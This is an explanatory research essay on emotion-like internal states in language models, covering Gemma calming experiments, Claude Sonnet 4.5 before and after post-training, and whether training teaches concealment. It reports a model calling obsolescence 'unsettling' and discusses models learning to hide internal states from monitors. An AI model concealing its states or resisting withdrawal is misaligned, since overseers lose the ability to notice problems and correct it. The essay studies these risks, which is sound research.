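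By this measure, training removed about two thirds of the internal signal and nearly all of the expression. This looks much more like a weaker state than a blocked one, since blocking would have left the middle layers near 1.5. But the measure depends on emotion words, so it could miss frustration that the model represents another way. It might still detect part of a hidden state, because in Sonnet the directions for deflected negative emotions still favour words for the hidden emotion. Nobody has looked for such directions in the retrained Gemma.

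Training also worked better at preventing a breakdown in Gemma than at stopping one already under way. The researchers took extremely frustrated replies, cut them off 200 tokens before the end and had the retrained model continue them. It still scored 5 or more in 38 per cent of cases, about as often as the base model. This parallels the process model's claim that reappraisal works best before an emotion has fully formed. A simpler explanation is that a language model tends to continue a text in the same style.

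*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) draws a different lesson from the same experiment. It argues that if training on a few hundred pairs can remove expressed frustration, a model's reports about itself are easily separated from the dispositions they would indicate in a person. The training did need little data, but the internal readings fell too, so Gemma is a poor example of a report changing while the model's internals stay the same.

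### What post-training did to Claude

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, also affects emotion, and in different directions for different models. When Soligo and colleagues had models continue replies that began neutrally, base Gemma became highly frustrated in 2 per cent of cases and post-trained Gemma in 6 per cent. The figure was zero for post-trained Qwen and OLMo.

Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity before and after post-training, using the same emotion directions for both versions. They took readings just before the reply, on both neutral and emotionally charged questions. Post-training raised the readings for "brooding", "reflective", "gloomy" and "sad", and lowered them for "playful", "exuberant", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful". Overall, the readings shifted towards less intense, less pleasant emotions.

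The replies changed in the same direction. When a user called the model basically perfect, the base version replied that it was flattered, while the finished version replied that the praise made it "a bit uncomfortable". Asked about being withdrawn from service, the base version wrote that it had no strong sense of self-preservation, while the finished version wrote that there was something unsettling about becoming obsolete. The researchers suggest that training may have pushed the model away from both flattery and hostility.

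This seems more like a change in temperament than suppression or reappraisal. It doesn't look like expressive suppression, since the finished model's internal state and its outputs are both gloomier. It doesn't look much like reappraisal either, because reappraisal should have effects that depend on the event. In Sonnet, the shifts on neutral and charged questions were almost the same (a correlation of 0.90), although somewhat larger on the charged ones.

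Where the researchers took their readings limits what the readings can show about hidden states. Activity just before a reply predicts its tone, and the changes were largest in the later layers, where the model prepares its words. Readings that reflect the planned tone will match the reply's tone whether or not the model is hiding something.

The comparison also assumes that each direction means the same thing in both versions of the model. Hollowell proposes checking this directly by deriving the directions again in the instruction-trained version of Gemma 2 27B and seeing how far they have moved, but has not done so.

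### Does training against emotion teach concealment?

Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a model not to express negative emotions may leave the emotions in place and teach the model to conceal them. This training rewards what the model writes, so a model with no anger and a model that blocks its anger can earn the same reward by writing the same polite email.

They also suggest, more speculatively, that a model which learns to conceal emotions might become more secretive or dishonest in general. The precedent is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere. Neither the Gemma experiment nor the comparison of Sonnet's two versions tests this idea.

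Experiments on Gemma test the first step and give evidence against it. Training to make Gemma calmer rewarded only its text, but the internal signal also fell. The experiment that trained only the last layers is especially informative because concealment was almost the only thing Gemma could learn that way, and it largely failed to learn it.

Soligo and colleagues nevertheless share the worry about more capable models. They suggest that Gemma's incoherent breakdowns may show that it can't control its output while a strong state is active. In a model with better control, blocking the state's expression might be easier than changing the state. They also trained only once on just 280 pairs, whereas a company might penalise emotional language over millions of replies. They are most wary of training emotion out of a model's written reasoning, where it can help people monitoring the model notice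 that something is wrong.

The source of the calm replies may matter too. Gemma wrote them after being told that both outcomes were wins, and training then taught it to respond the same way without that reassurance. If the researchers had instead told Gemma to hide its frustration and trained it on the results, it might have learned to hide. The different instruction might also have made no difference, since Gemma would be trained only on the text of the replies, and the two sets could look alike. Training Gemma both ways and comparing the middle layers would test the warning fairly directly.

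### Hide it or see it differently

No published study seems to have told a model to hide an emotion in one condition and to see the situation differently in another, and then measured the emotion inside the model in both. *Towards Human-Like Interaction* applies Gross's distinction to language models but does not make this comparison. In other work on reappraisal and language models, the model helps a person reappraise, as with users' stress in *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026).

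Gemma's impossible puzzles would suit such a study well because the frustration comes from repeated failure, so the prompt doesn't have to name it. This avoids a problem with Dana's prompt and nearly every experiment on forbidden words. One group of prompts could ask Gemma to keep its tone professional, a second could explain that proving a puzzle impossible counts as success, and a third could add an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

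To keep the wording equal, the researchers could give Gemma the same calm reply to continue in every condition and take their readings on that reply. Expressive suppression should leave frustration in the middle layers close to its level in the third group, while reappraisal should lower both the frustration and the reading for how unpleasant the failure is. The original Gemma may be a poor subject, though, because Soligo and colleagues found that telling it to stay calm did not work reliably. To measure concealment, the study would also need a model that becomes frustrated but can keep its replies polite.
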